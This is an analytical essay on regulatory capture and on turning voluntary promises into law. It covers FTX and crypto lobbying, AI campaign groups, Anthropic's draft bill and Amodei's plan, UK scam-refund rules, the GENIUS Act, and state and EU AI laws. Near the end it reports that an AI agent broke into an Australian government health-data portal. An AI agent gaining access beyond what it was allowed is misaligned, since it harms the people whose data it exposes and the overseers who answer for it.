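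The potential damages are large enough to affect decisions. If a company worth $1 trillion loses 5% of its value when a false statement is exposed, its shareholders lose $50 billion, and those who bought while the statement was inflating the price could claim part of that. However, securities law protects investors from losses rather than the public from dangerous models. If a developer secretly skips a safety test and launches early, the share price may rise, and investors can claim damages only if the truth emerges and the price falls.

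Shareholders also control the main way to enforce Anthropic's public-benefit duty. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders can sue a company's directors for neglecting that duty, but the public cannot. For a listed company, a $2 million stake is enough to sue. An investor could use such a suit to defend a safety promise, but few would if breaking the promise had made them richer.

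Consumer-protection and securities law would not normally punish a developer for truthfully announcing that it will no longer pause. Larger penalties for false statements could even encourage weaker promises, since a cautious lawyer would advise the company to write "we aim to" instead of "we will".

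## Industry influence over rules and regulators

Legal penalties depend on what the law forbids and how hard agencies enforce it, and companies spend heavily to influence both. Much of this spending is legitimate, because a company often knows things about its business that lawmakers need to hear. Regulatory capture is a more serious charge, and donations and meetings alone do not prove it.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

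In 1971, the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire their own regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. He listed four things an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, action against substitute products, and help fixing prices. Control over entry was often worth more to an industry than cash. American oil refiners, for example, preferred limits on imports to a subsidy because they would have had to share a subsidy with every new refiner. By Stigler's figures, the limits cost the public $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

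Stigler's article became the best-known statement of the idea of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never used the phrase. Stigler later wrote that researchers should infer a law's real purpose from who gained from it.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that method. Nearly every regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for winners will always find some. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

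1. Set out what the public interest required, specifically enough that others could show the account to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant to cause this shift, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket relying on the purposes written into statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, because companies rarely record their intentions, but they think false accusations are the more common mistake.

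Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. They also describe "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets an agency to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them. They consider this more typical of recent decades than the barriers to entry that worried Stigler.

### FTX in Washington

FTX appears to have spent about $100 million on campaign contributions, according to Dennis Kelleher's *Crypto, FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried, SEC, CFTC, Banking Regulators and the Revolving Door* (2022). Prosecutors later alleged that this money came from customers' deposits. Kelleher also counted 13 former officials of the CFTC, the derivatives regulator, who worked for FTX as employees, lawyers, lobbyists or consultants. One was Mark Wetjen, a former acting chairman of the agency. CoinDesk's *Crypto Lawyers Share Blame for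 FTX, Other Disasters, CFTC Commissioner Says* (2023) describes him as among FTX's most prominent names. Kelleher runs Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The group opposed FTX's plans at the time and says it turned down $1 million or more from Bankman-Fried.

One of FTX's two main goals was to pass a Senate bill that would put the CFTC in charge of the market for bitcoin and similar tokens. The CFTC could already punish fraud in that market, but it could not write rules for the exchanges. Kelleher argues that the industry wanted the CFTC to oversee it because the CFTC was the smallest and weakest financial regulator. The agency's budget was about a sixth of the SEC's.

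FTX also wanted permission to clear derivatives directly, without brokers. When an American trades futures, a broker normally collects a deposit, called margin, and covers the loss if the customer can't pay. If the broker can't pay either, a clearing house covers it. Under FTX's plan, software would recalculate each customer's margin at least once a second, day and night, and automatically sell the customer's position if the margin ran short. FTX would put up a $250 million fund to cover any remaining losses.

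| FTX's aim | Position when FTX collapsed in November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Access to the regulator | Ten meetings with the CFTC's chairman in 14 months |
| A crypto bill favoring the CFTC | Support from senior senators in both parties and from the chairman, but no committee vote |
| Direct clearing of derivatives | A public roundtable on the plan, but no decision |

FTX's intentions and methods are clear, but policy did not shift, because FTX got neither the bill nor the approval it sought. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this was an attempt at capture. Nobody can say whether the CFTC would have turned down the application, because FTX went bankrupt before the agency decided.

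The bill is also a poor example of a law against the public interest, because it would have made exchanges keep customers' assets separate from their own, which FTX was not doing. Kelleher had other objections, including that it narrowed the definition of a security and let exchanges certify their own products. Bankman-Fried may have supported it because he expected weak enforcement or wanted to look respectable.

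A better argument for some degree of capture is that the CFTC did not ask enough about FTX's unregulated companies. The agency said it had no authority to investigate them. Kelleher replies that FTX badly needed the CFTC's approval, so the agency could have demanded almost any document as a condition. This is persuasive, because the $250 million had to come from FTX's parent company, which made the parent's finances relevant. But an agency can fail to ask questions for many reasons, and there is no evidence that the meetings or the former officials caused this failure.

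Customers fared much better where the CFTC did have authority. LedgerX, the derivatives company that made the application, was FTX's only solvent affiliate with its customers' funds intact, according to FIA's *Lessons from the year of crypto* (2023). FIA is a trade association for the futures industry, including the brokers FTX wanted to remove, so it had a commercial reason to oppose the plan. Its main objection was still sound. FTX would have combined jobs normally done by separate companies that act as checks on one another.

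### Fairshake and the dropped cases

After FTX failed, other crypto companies built a larger and more disciplined campaign operation through Fairshake, a super PAC. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Most of Fairshake's money came from Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. With two sister groups, it spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections, and 53 of the 58 candidates it supported won.

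That record overstates the industry's influence, because many of those candidates would have won anyway. The groups spent the most in Ohio, about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto critic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost by less than four points while Trump carried the state by eleven, so Brown might well have lost without that spending.

Fairshake may have had more influence on politicians who were not up for election. It also spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and its advertisements hardly mentioned crypto. It entered 2025 with more than $100 million left. A legislator who opposed the industry could expect attack advertisements on whatever subject voters cared about most. Carpenter and Moss note that economists have modelled this kind of threat separately from bribery, because an industry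 may get what it wants without giving the politician anything.

In 2025, under new leadership, the SEC dropped much of its crypto enforcement. In February it dismissed its lawsuit against Coinbase, which it had accused of running an unregistered exchange, and in May it dismissed its case against Binance.

The industry saw these dismissals as an overdue correction. The SEC had sued companies for breaking rules that it had not explained how to follow. In 2023 a federal appeals court found that the SEC had no good reason to reject a bitcoin fund, and in January 2025 another appeals court found that it had not adequately explained its refusal to write crypto rules. Voters had also elected a president who promised to change the policy. Carpenter and Moss are more reluctant to diagnose capture when voters have backed a change.

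Critics saw the SEC's decision to drop its case against Coinbase as a sign of regulatory capture. A judge had allowed most of the case to proceed in 2024, so it was viable. The SEC said it was dropping the case to help reform its approach to crypto, and that the decision did not depend on the merits.

The two cases should be judged differently. The Coinbase case was mainly about which rules applied to an exchange, and reasonable people disagreed about that long before Fairshake existed. In the Binance case, the SEC had also alleged that the company could mix customers' assets with its own and divert them to a firm its founder controlled. Reforming the registration rules did not require the SEC to drop that allegation. But Binance had already pleaded guilty to other charges in 2023 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

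A few weeks before the SEC dismissed its case against Binance, an Abu Dhabi investment fund had agreed to invest $2 billion in Binance using a stablecoin issued by the Trump family's crypto company. The deal gave people a reason for suspicion, and the Binance dismissal comes closer to regulatory capture than the Coinbase one. But there is no public proof that the deal affected the SEC's decision.

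### The stablecoin law

Congress passed the GENIUS Act in July 2025 with votes from both parties, and the heads of several crypto companies attended the signing. They had lobbied for a law that imposed duties on them, including holding full reserves behind every token. Stigler's theory can explain their support, because government approval makes a product easier to sell. The law can also serve the public, since no federal law had previously required these reserves.

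The ban on issuers paying interest to token holders looks most like Stigler's examples. Under the ban, an issuer that holds $100 in government debt earning 4% keeps the $4, and the customer gets nothing. Banks lobbied for the ban because interest-bearing tokens would compete with bank deposits. Coinbase's chief executive had argued for letting customers receive interest, but an issuer content to keep the $4 had little reason to complain.

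The ban on stablecoin interest has a public-interest argument behind it, since banks say they need deposits to make loans. But it also protects banks from a competing product at customers' expense. At most, the law shows weak capture, because customers lose the interest but are still better off with legally required reserves than with the promises Tether made in 2017. Some Democrats also demanded that Congress bar the president's family from the stablecoin business, but it declined. That conflict of interest is serious, but it concerns government officials more than industry lobbying.

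### Campaign groups for and against AI rules

AI investors openly copied Fairshake. In August 2025, a super PAC called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and one of its leaders had advised Fairshake. It called for a single national AI policy and opposed candidates who supported strict state AI laws. Meta set up its own campaign groups. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

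Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that the industry's groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterms and that the groups favoring safety rules did well. It found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so some of the losses may have had little to do with AI.

Fairshake also had an easier task. Few voters in 2024 had strong opinions about how the government should regulate crypto exchanges, so a politician could support the industry at little risk. By 2026, voters were "unhappy about AI", according to an expert quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A donation is worth less to a candidate if accepting it loses votes. Fairshake also faced no opponent with comparable money, whereas AI companies were funding both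 sides.

The results weaken the case that AI companies have captured Congress, but elections are only one way to influence a law. Voters pay much less attention to a law's detailed wording than to a campaign.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

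The clause overriding state laws was the most worrying part. Carpenter and Moss describe how two federal banking agencies blocked states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks and federal savings institutions in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. They treat such preemption as a possible tool of corrosive capture, because a weak national rule can replace a stronger state one. A company that supports federal regulation may therefore be asking for less regulation overall.

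In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative text and that his staff had gone beyond their task in writing it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said he had not read the draft. He admitted that it should not have looked like a finished bill and that its clause on state laws was too broad, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He denied that Anthropic had given up on stricter regulation.

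Such mistakes are plausible in a fast-growing company, but not very reassuring. A chief executive who campaigns for AI laws had not read the draft law his company was showing to Congress. The draft was also weaker than his public position. In June, he had called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

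Anthropic had also sought changes to an earlier safety bill, California's SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. In July 2024, it asked legislators to drop the bill's planned state AI regulator and rely less on penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted several of its suggestions, but the governor vetoed the bill. Amodei says the company has tried to get the strictest rules that were politically realistic, and that both opponents of regulation and safety advocates have criticized it.

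The leaked draft did not lead to a law, so the episode does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test. It is better evidence of how publicity limits influence, because Anthropic promised to change the wording only after outsiders could read it. Publishing the text that companies send to lawmakers would cost almost nothing and would make this kind of correction routine.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's charge

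Amodei published a much stronger plan on November 30. Amodei sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes the details, which differ sharply from the October draft:

| | Draft bill, October | Plan, November |
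|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | No license needed | Government agencies, or testers they license |
| Power to stop a model | Only after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | An agency could block release or training if safeguards do not match the model's abilities |
| State laws | Some overridden | States free to go further in most areas |

Amodei also says complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has started with its own 14-day wait.

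David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses are building (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

The argument about fixed costs is sound economics. Sam Peltzman, the economist who revised Stigler's theory, observed that even safety rules can favor large companies (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Established drug companies can afford trials that small ones can't, and many small banks disappeared after the 2010 financial reforms. If the new AI rules cost each developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them at its recent rate, while a startup with $20 million in revenue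 could not pay.

Whether the startup has to pay depends on who the law covers. A law limited to the most capable models would not apply to a bank's custom model for reading loan applications, so Sacks's example is weaker than his general point. But abilities now found only in the largest developers' models will spread to smaller and cheaper ones. Lawmakers would then have to either keep the threshold and start covering small companies, or raise it and exempt models that were once considered dangerous. Safety advocates would object to raising it because, as VandeHei and Allen note, people can download and customize small models in ways that leave few safeguards.

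Safeguard requirements could be hardest on developers that let anyone download their models. These developers cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model or withdraw it after finding a problem, so they might be unable to comply however much they spent. A strict threshold would then close that part of the market and send some of its customers to companies like Anthropic, which would gain a substantial commercial benefit even if the danger were real.

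The speed limit could help or hurt the leading company, depending on which models it covers. Suppose one developer finishes a powerful model on January 1 and a competitor finishes a slightly weaker one on April 1. If both must wait 90 days before using their models to build the next generation, the leader keeps its three-month advantage. If the competitor's model falls below the threshold and is exempt from the wait, both can start on the same day. The choice of threshold therefore affects competition as well as safety.

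Anthropic has other reasons to favor a slower race. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argued that Amodei's September call to pace development might be sincere but would also give leading labs time to deal with the backlogs that rapid progress creates. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), written from the left, supported regulation but opposed letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

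The plan's critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in startups would benefit from lighter rules. Chipmakers would lose sales if the government limited computing power. However, Parekh notes that Amodei now prefers limits based on what a model can do, which would not directly reduce demand for chips. An interest on either side is a reason to check the argument, but Carpenter and Moss are right that it cannot show whether a charge of capture is true.

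By their test, Sacks's charge fails for now, because Congress has not passed the plan and no policy has changed. The plan also fits Stigler's theory badly in some respects, since few industries ask for an agency that can stop their main product before it is finished, or offer to remain fully open to lawsuits. But the plan could become a case of capture as Congress fills in the details. Warning signs would include a large flat fee, an exemption for models already on sale, or official tests that only the leading labs' own methods can satisfy. Congress could reduce the burden on small developers by funding their tests with a levy on the largest ones.

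A weak law would also suit the labs. In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the federal railroad commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss caution that his letter shows only what one lawyer expected of the commission, but some AI proposals would make the strategy it describes possible. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh found that they named no enforcer, waiting period or role for government. In September, the leading labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

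Amodei's September proposal had a similar weakness. He compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. The November plan partly addresses this objection by giving an agency the power to block a model.

### Influence through expertise

AI companies could influence regulators without spending anything on elections. They have the most capable models, the computers to run them and many of the people who understand them best. Some congressional offices asked Anthropic for legal text on advanced AI. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff call this kind of lobbying a "legislative subsidy", because the lobbyist does work that a legislator would otherwise have to do or pay for. The legislator may agree with the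 goal and still adopt a definition that happens to suit the company.

A lab that controls information about its models can keep a worrying result private to avoid rules, or emphasize the danger to get rules imposed on its competitors. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. To find out whether those employees are right, Congress has to rely largely on the companies or on evaluators the companies have given access.

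Officials can also adopt an industry's view of a problem because they spend their days with its experts. In the book edited by Carpenter and Moss, the law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. An AI regulator would be especially exposed to it, since many of the people qualified to work there would have trained at a leading lab and might hope to return. Its officials might regard a short delay as drastic because everyone they consult does. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard of proof to this claim as to any other, so a shared outlook counts as capture only if companies deliberately created it for their own benefit and the public lost as a result.

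Banning industry experts would leave the agency unable to do its job. A narrower rule could keep recent employees from deciding cases that involve their old company. Japan's working group similarly advised that staff on loan from crypto exchanges stay out of token reviews. The agency would also need its own computers and enough money to compete for staff. Evaluators embedded in a company could help if they reported to the agency and the agency could replace them, because officials would then have a source of information the company did not control.

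## What changed when voluntary rules became law

The best evidence on what a law adds to a voluntary promise comes from Britain. Banks there promised in 2019 to refund customers who fell for a common type of fraud, and since October 2024 the law has required them to.

### Five years of voluntary refunds

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, perhaps by posing as the victim's bank or as a builder with an unpaid bill. British law already made banks refund most payments that a customer had not approved, but victims of these scams approve the payment themselves. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted £354 million of losses to APP scams in 2018. Banks returned about £83 million, or 23%.

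That year the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) set up a group of industry and consumer representatives, with an independent chair, to write a code. The code took effect in May 2019, according to the PSR's *The Contingent Reimbursement Model (CRM) Code*. Signing was voluntary. Banks that signed promised to refund customers who were not to blame, and the Lending Standards Board, an industry-funded body, checked on those banks.

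The early reviews were mixed. The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *response to the LSB review of the CRM code* (2020) said the code's impact so far "appears to have been small". The Lending Standards Board's *Review of adherence to the CRM Code published by the LSB* (2022) found that banks were making more effort to prevent scams but still applied the code inconsistently.

The Payment Systems Regulator then began to name banks. This table shows how much six of them returned of what their customers lost. It combines the regulator's *PSR publishes first APP scams performance report* for 2022, *PSR publishes latest APP scams performance report for 2023*, and *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026), whose data end on October 7, 2024.

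| Bank | Signed the code | 2022 | 2023 | 2024, to October 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide | Yes | 78% | 87% | 85% |
| HSBC | Yes | 73% | 76% | 68% |
| TSB | No | 91% | 88% | 80% |
| Monzo | No | 22% | 17% | 25% |
| Danske Bank | No | 20% | 13% | 24% |
| AIB | No | 10% | 9% | 31% |
| All 14 large groups | | 61% | 67% | 60% |

TSB stayed out of the code but had its own refund guarantee, and it paid more than most signatories. Some signatories paid much less than they had led customers to expect. In 2024, Lloyds returned 49% of losses and Starling 55%.

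In 2023, banks that had signed the voluntary code returned 68% of scam losses and non-signatories returned 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). This looks far better than the record of the chemical industry's code, but more than half of the gap depends on how one bank, TSB, is classified. The 17% excludes TSB, and including it raises the non-signatories' figure to 48%. Banks that already meant to pay refunds also had less reason to refuse to sign.

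The rise across the whole market, from 23% in 2018 to 61% in 2022, is harder to dismiss. By then the code covered about 90% of the relevant payments, so a few generous banks joining could not explain the rise. The two figures come from different surveys, but a change in definitions is unlikely to account for 38 percentage points. The code probably worked for most customers of most large banks. A regulator had started the code and by 2021 was openly working toward compulsory refunds, which helped.

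### What compulsion added

Since October 7, 2024, almost every British bank and payment firm has had to follow the same rules for domestic payments:

1. The victim's bank refunds the loss, normally within five business days.
2. The bank that received the stolen money pays half of the refund.
3. The bank may deduct up to £100 and need not refund more than £85,000 per claim.
4. The bank can refuse if the customer was too careless, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.
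5. The rules do not cover payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, or most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but reduced it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Ramsey in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of claims and 95% of the money in them, so most victims are unaffected by the cut, but it matters a great deal to the few people who lose their life savings.

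The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of their losses, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60% from 2024 because it leaves out claims that the rules do not cover, though the regulator made a similar comparison in *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*. Suppose customers report losses of £100, of which £26 went to crypto exchanges. If banks refund 88% of the other £74, victims get back £65, or 65% of their total losses.

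Frontier Economics used a single, broader measure for the periods before and after the change, and found that refunds rose from 54% of losses to 65%. The starting figure is below the regulator's 60%, probably because Frontier collected data from 23 firms, including smaller ones that had never signed the code. The 11-point increase is worth about £39 million a year to victims, but it is much smaller than the increase under the voluntary code.

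Most of the non-signatories refund more now that the rules are law. Several larger ones raised their refund rates by 17 to 27 percentage points, and one small firm by about 45. They still returned 21% to 45% of losses in 2025, compared with 48% to 94% at the firms that had followed the code or, like TSB, had their own guarantee. Some of this gap comes from how firms record claims and how many of their customers' payments went to crypto exchanges, but firms also use their discretion differently. Non-signatories took the optional deduction in 93% of cases, compared with 53% for the other group. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims because it thought the customer had been careless, while others never used that exception.

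### The banks that received the money

Under the code, usually only the victim's bank paid, so the bank where the criminal had opened an account had little financial reason to look closely at its own customers. Many of the criminals' accounts were at smaller firms that had never signed the code. In 2024, fraud made up £3,132 of every £1 million that the payments company Prepay Technologies received, compared with £67 at NatWest.

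After receiving banks had to pay half the cost of reimbursing fraud victims, the five firms in Frontier's sample with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. One firm outside the code said the new liability led its chief executive to review its fraud controls and was "the main driver behind the investment" in new ones. A voluntary code would have struggled to achieve this, because the firms with the highest fraud rates had the most to lose by joining.

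Overall, Frontier estimates that the value of APP scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. That estimate is uncertain because the law applied to every firm at once, which left no comparison group. Losses in the first half of 2024 were also already 18% lower than a year earlier, months before the law took effect. Frontier treats those months as a period when firms were preparing, which is plausible because the regulator had published the final rules in December 2023, but fraud may also have been falling for other reasons.

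Criminals also moved to international payments, which the rules do not cover, and losses there rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and handling claims. If the law caused all of the rise in international scams, and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the law's net effect ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier thinks the true effect is better, since fraud would probably have grown without the law.

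UK Finance objects that its own figures, which count claims when banks close them, show APP fraud rising by 19% in 2025. Frontier counts scams when they happen and leaves out those that victims take more than six months to report. Both sets of figures can be right, because a bank may not close a claim for an investment scam from early 2024 until late 2025. It will take another year or two of data to settle how much these late-reported scams have fallen.

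The regulator chose and paid Frontier, so the evaluation may have favored the regulator. But Frontier published an estimate in which the benefits might be close to zero, which an evaluator trying to please its client would be unlikely to do.

So far there is no sign that customers have become reckless or that firms have left the market, both of which some opponents had expected. Banks reject about 3% of claims because the customer was careless, and in a survey in early 2025 only 24% of consumers knew the refund rules existed.

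Frontier also looked at the effect of naming banks, which began a year before compulsory refunds. Firms mostly used the rankings to compare themselves with competitors, and customers did not noticeably leave the banks at the bottom. This is discouraging for scorecards of AI companies, which are not backed by any liability. The Payment Systems Regulator has published only totals for the period since October 2024, so customers now know less about how their own bank treats victims than they did under the voluntary code. The regulator plans a formal consultation on the policy in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap*.

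### Stablecoin reports with criminal penalties

The US GENIUS Act turns stablecoin issuers' promises about reserves into legal duties. It takes effect on January 18, 2027, so there are no results yet. The best way to judge it is to compare the rules set out in Counsel Stack's *Requirements for issuing payment stablecoins* with what Tether did when its promise of full reserves was voluntary.

| Tether in 2017 and 2018 | Approved US issuers from 2027 |
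|---|---|
| An accountant's review on one agreed evening | A report every month, examined by a registered accounting firm |
| Public assurances that no named person had to certify | Certification of each report by the chief executive and finance chief |
| $625 million of reserves sent to Bitfinex | No pledging or reuse of reserves, with narrow exceptions |
| No audit | A published annual audit for issuers with more than $50 billion of tokens |

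An executive who certifies a report knowing that it is false commits a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the act is willful. Tether's owners paid fines out of company money, but a convicted executive has to serve a prison sentence personally, which gives managers a stronger reason not to make false statements.

The monthly check still has the main weakness of Tether's 2017 review. Under one federal regulator's proposed rules, each report would describe the reserves at noon on the last day of the month, according to Dechert's *GENIUS Act*. An issuer would know the time of every check a year in advance, so it could borrow money for the day without its executives certifying anything false. Visits from government examiners and the ban on reusing reserves would have to cover what the monthly report missed.

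In *What Does the GENIUS Act Require of Accountants?*, Johanns (2025) explains that the monthly examination is a form of attestation, and that management sets the criteria for its own statement. The accounting firm must register with the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, but the PCAOB has maintained that it has no authority to inspect work on reserve reports. Johanns therefore asks why Congress required registration if nobody will check the quality of the examinations.

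The Regulatory Review's *Auditing Payment Stablecoins Under the GENIUS Act* argues that monthly checks would probably have exposed TerraUSD's problems before it collapsed. That seems wrong, because TerraUSD's issuer never claimed to hold a dollar for each token, and the token's dependence on Luna was public. An accountant could have confirmed every month that the system worked as described, until the week it failed. Requiring real reserves, rather than more frequent reports, would have prevented the collapse.

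The audit requirement is the strongest part of the law, because the accounts must disclose dealings with related companies, like Tether's with Bitfinex. But it may apply to very few companies at first. Circle, which issues the second-largest stablecoin, already has to publish audited accounts because it is listed on the stock market. Tether is far above the $50 billion threshold, but the rule covers only approved American issuers, and the company behind USDT is based in El Salvador.

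Foreign issuers can enter the American market by registering with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, but the Treasury must first find their home country's rules comparable. Until July 2028, American exchanges can keep selling tokens from unapproved issuers, provided that foreign issuers can comply with lawful orders such as a demand to freeze tokens. Tether has launched a separate, much smaller token for Americans through a US bank. American issuers with up to $10 billion of tokens can choose state supervision if the state's rules are similar enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026).

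Regulators missed their July 2026 deadline for finishing the detailed GENIUS Act rules, according to The Block's *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November* (2026). The OCC published its final rule in October. It covers reserves, audits, supervision and the withdrawal of an issuer's approval, but leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026).

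### AI laws built on safety frameworks

Lawmakers have also started to make parts of AI companies' safety frameworks compulsory. Three American states and the European Union now have such rules.

| Rules | Start | Main promise they harden | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The state attorney general, after the fact |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, with faster incident reports | A new state office and the attorney general |
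| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Allow outside review | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | Assess severe risks and keep them acceptable | The European Commission's AI Office |

SB 53's heavier duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and build the most computationally demanding models. Many of them had already promised to publish a framework in the Seoul commitments. The main change is that California's attorney general can now sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation if it ignores its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

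California's SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. The developer must explain how it sets its thresholds, but the law sets none. The developer can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026. Anthropic had also written a separate compliance document for California and described its better-known policy as voluntary. If other companies do the same, they can keep their most ambitious promises in a document that is harder for the state to enforce.

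In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Under SB 53, the attorney general could ask a court to decide what would previously have been an argument about good faith, though a vague clause would still favor the company that wrote it.

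New York's law is similar to California's but requires faster reports and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version dropped this ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

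A $1 million fine is about 0.006% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of roughly $17 billion, or about eight minutes' worth. Even a developer certain to be caught would save money by paying the fine rather than delaying a major model by a day. A court's finding against the developer could do more damage than the fine by helping shareholders sue and driving away staff.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires annual independent audits of large developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes its law as the first in any state to do so. If developers can hire and replace their own auditors, the law will share the main weakness of Gujarat's old audit system.

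The EU's approach mixes voluntary and compulsory rules. The AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one recognized way to meet those duties. Companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but they must then show the AI Office that they comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

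That chapter comes closest to turning the hardest Seoul promise into law. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. The company still makes the first judgment, but the AI Office can demand the evidence, and the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's recent rate of revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion, which a company would consider before releasing a model a few weeks early.

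### Reporting an incident within 72 hours

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

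New York's rule gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California's gives them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both deadlines are much shorter than a wait of about three months, but the American rules probably would not have helped Australia. The reports go to state officials in New York or California, who have no general duty to warn a foreign government. The deadlines also run only from when the developer learns of the incident, and an agent's break-in may go unnoticed for weeks.

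The definitions are a bigger obstacle. In California, an incident usually counts only if it causes death or injury, or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or $1 billion in damage. New York rewrote its law to follow California's closely. A break-in with minor effects would probably not count. The EU code fits such a case better, because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. But the code might still not cover an incident in Australia.

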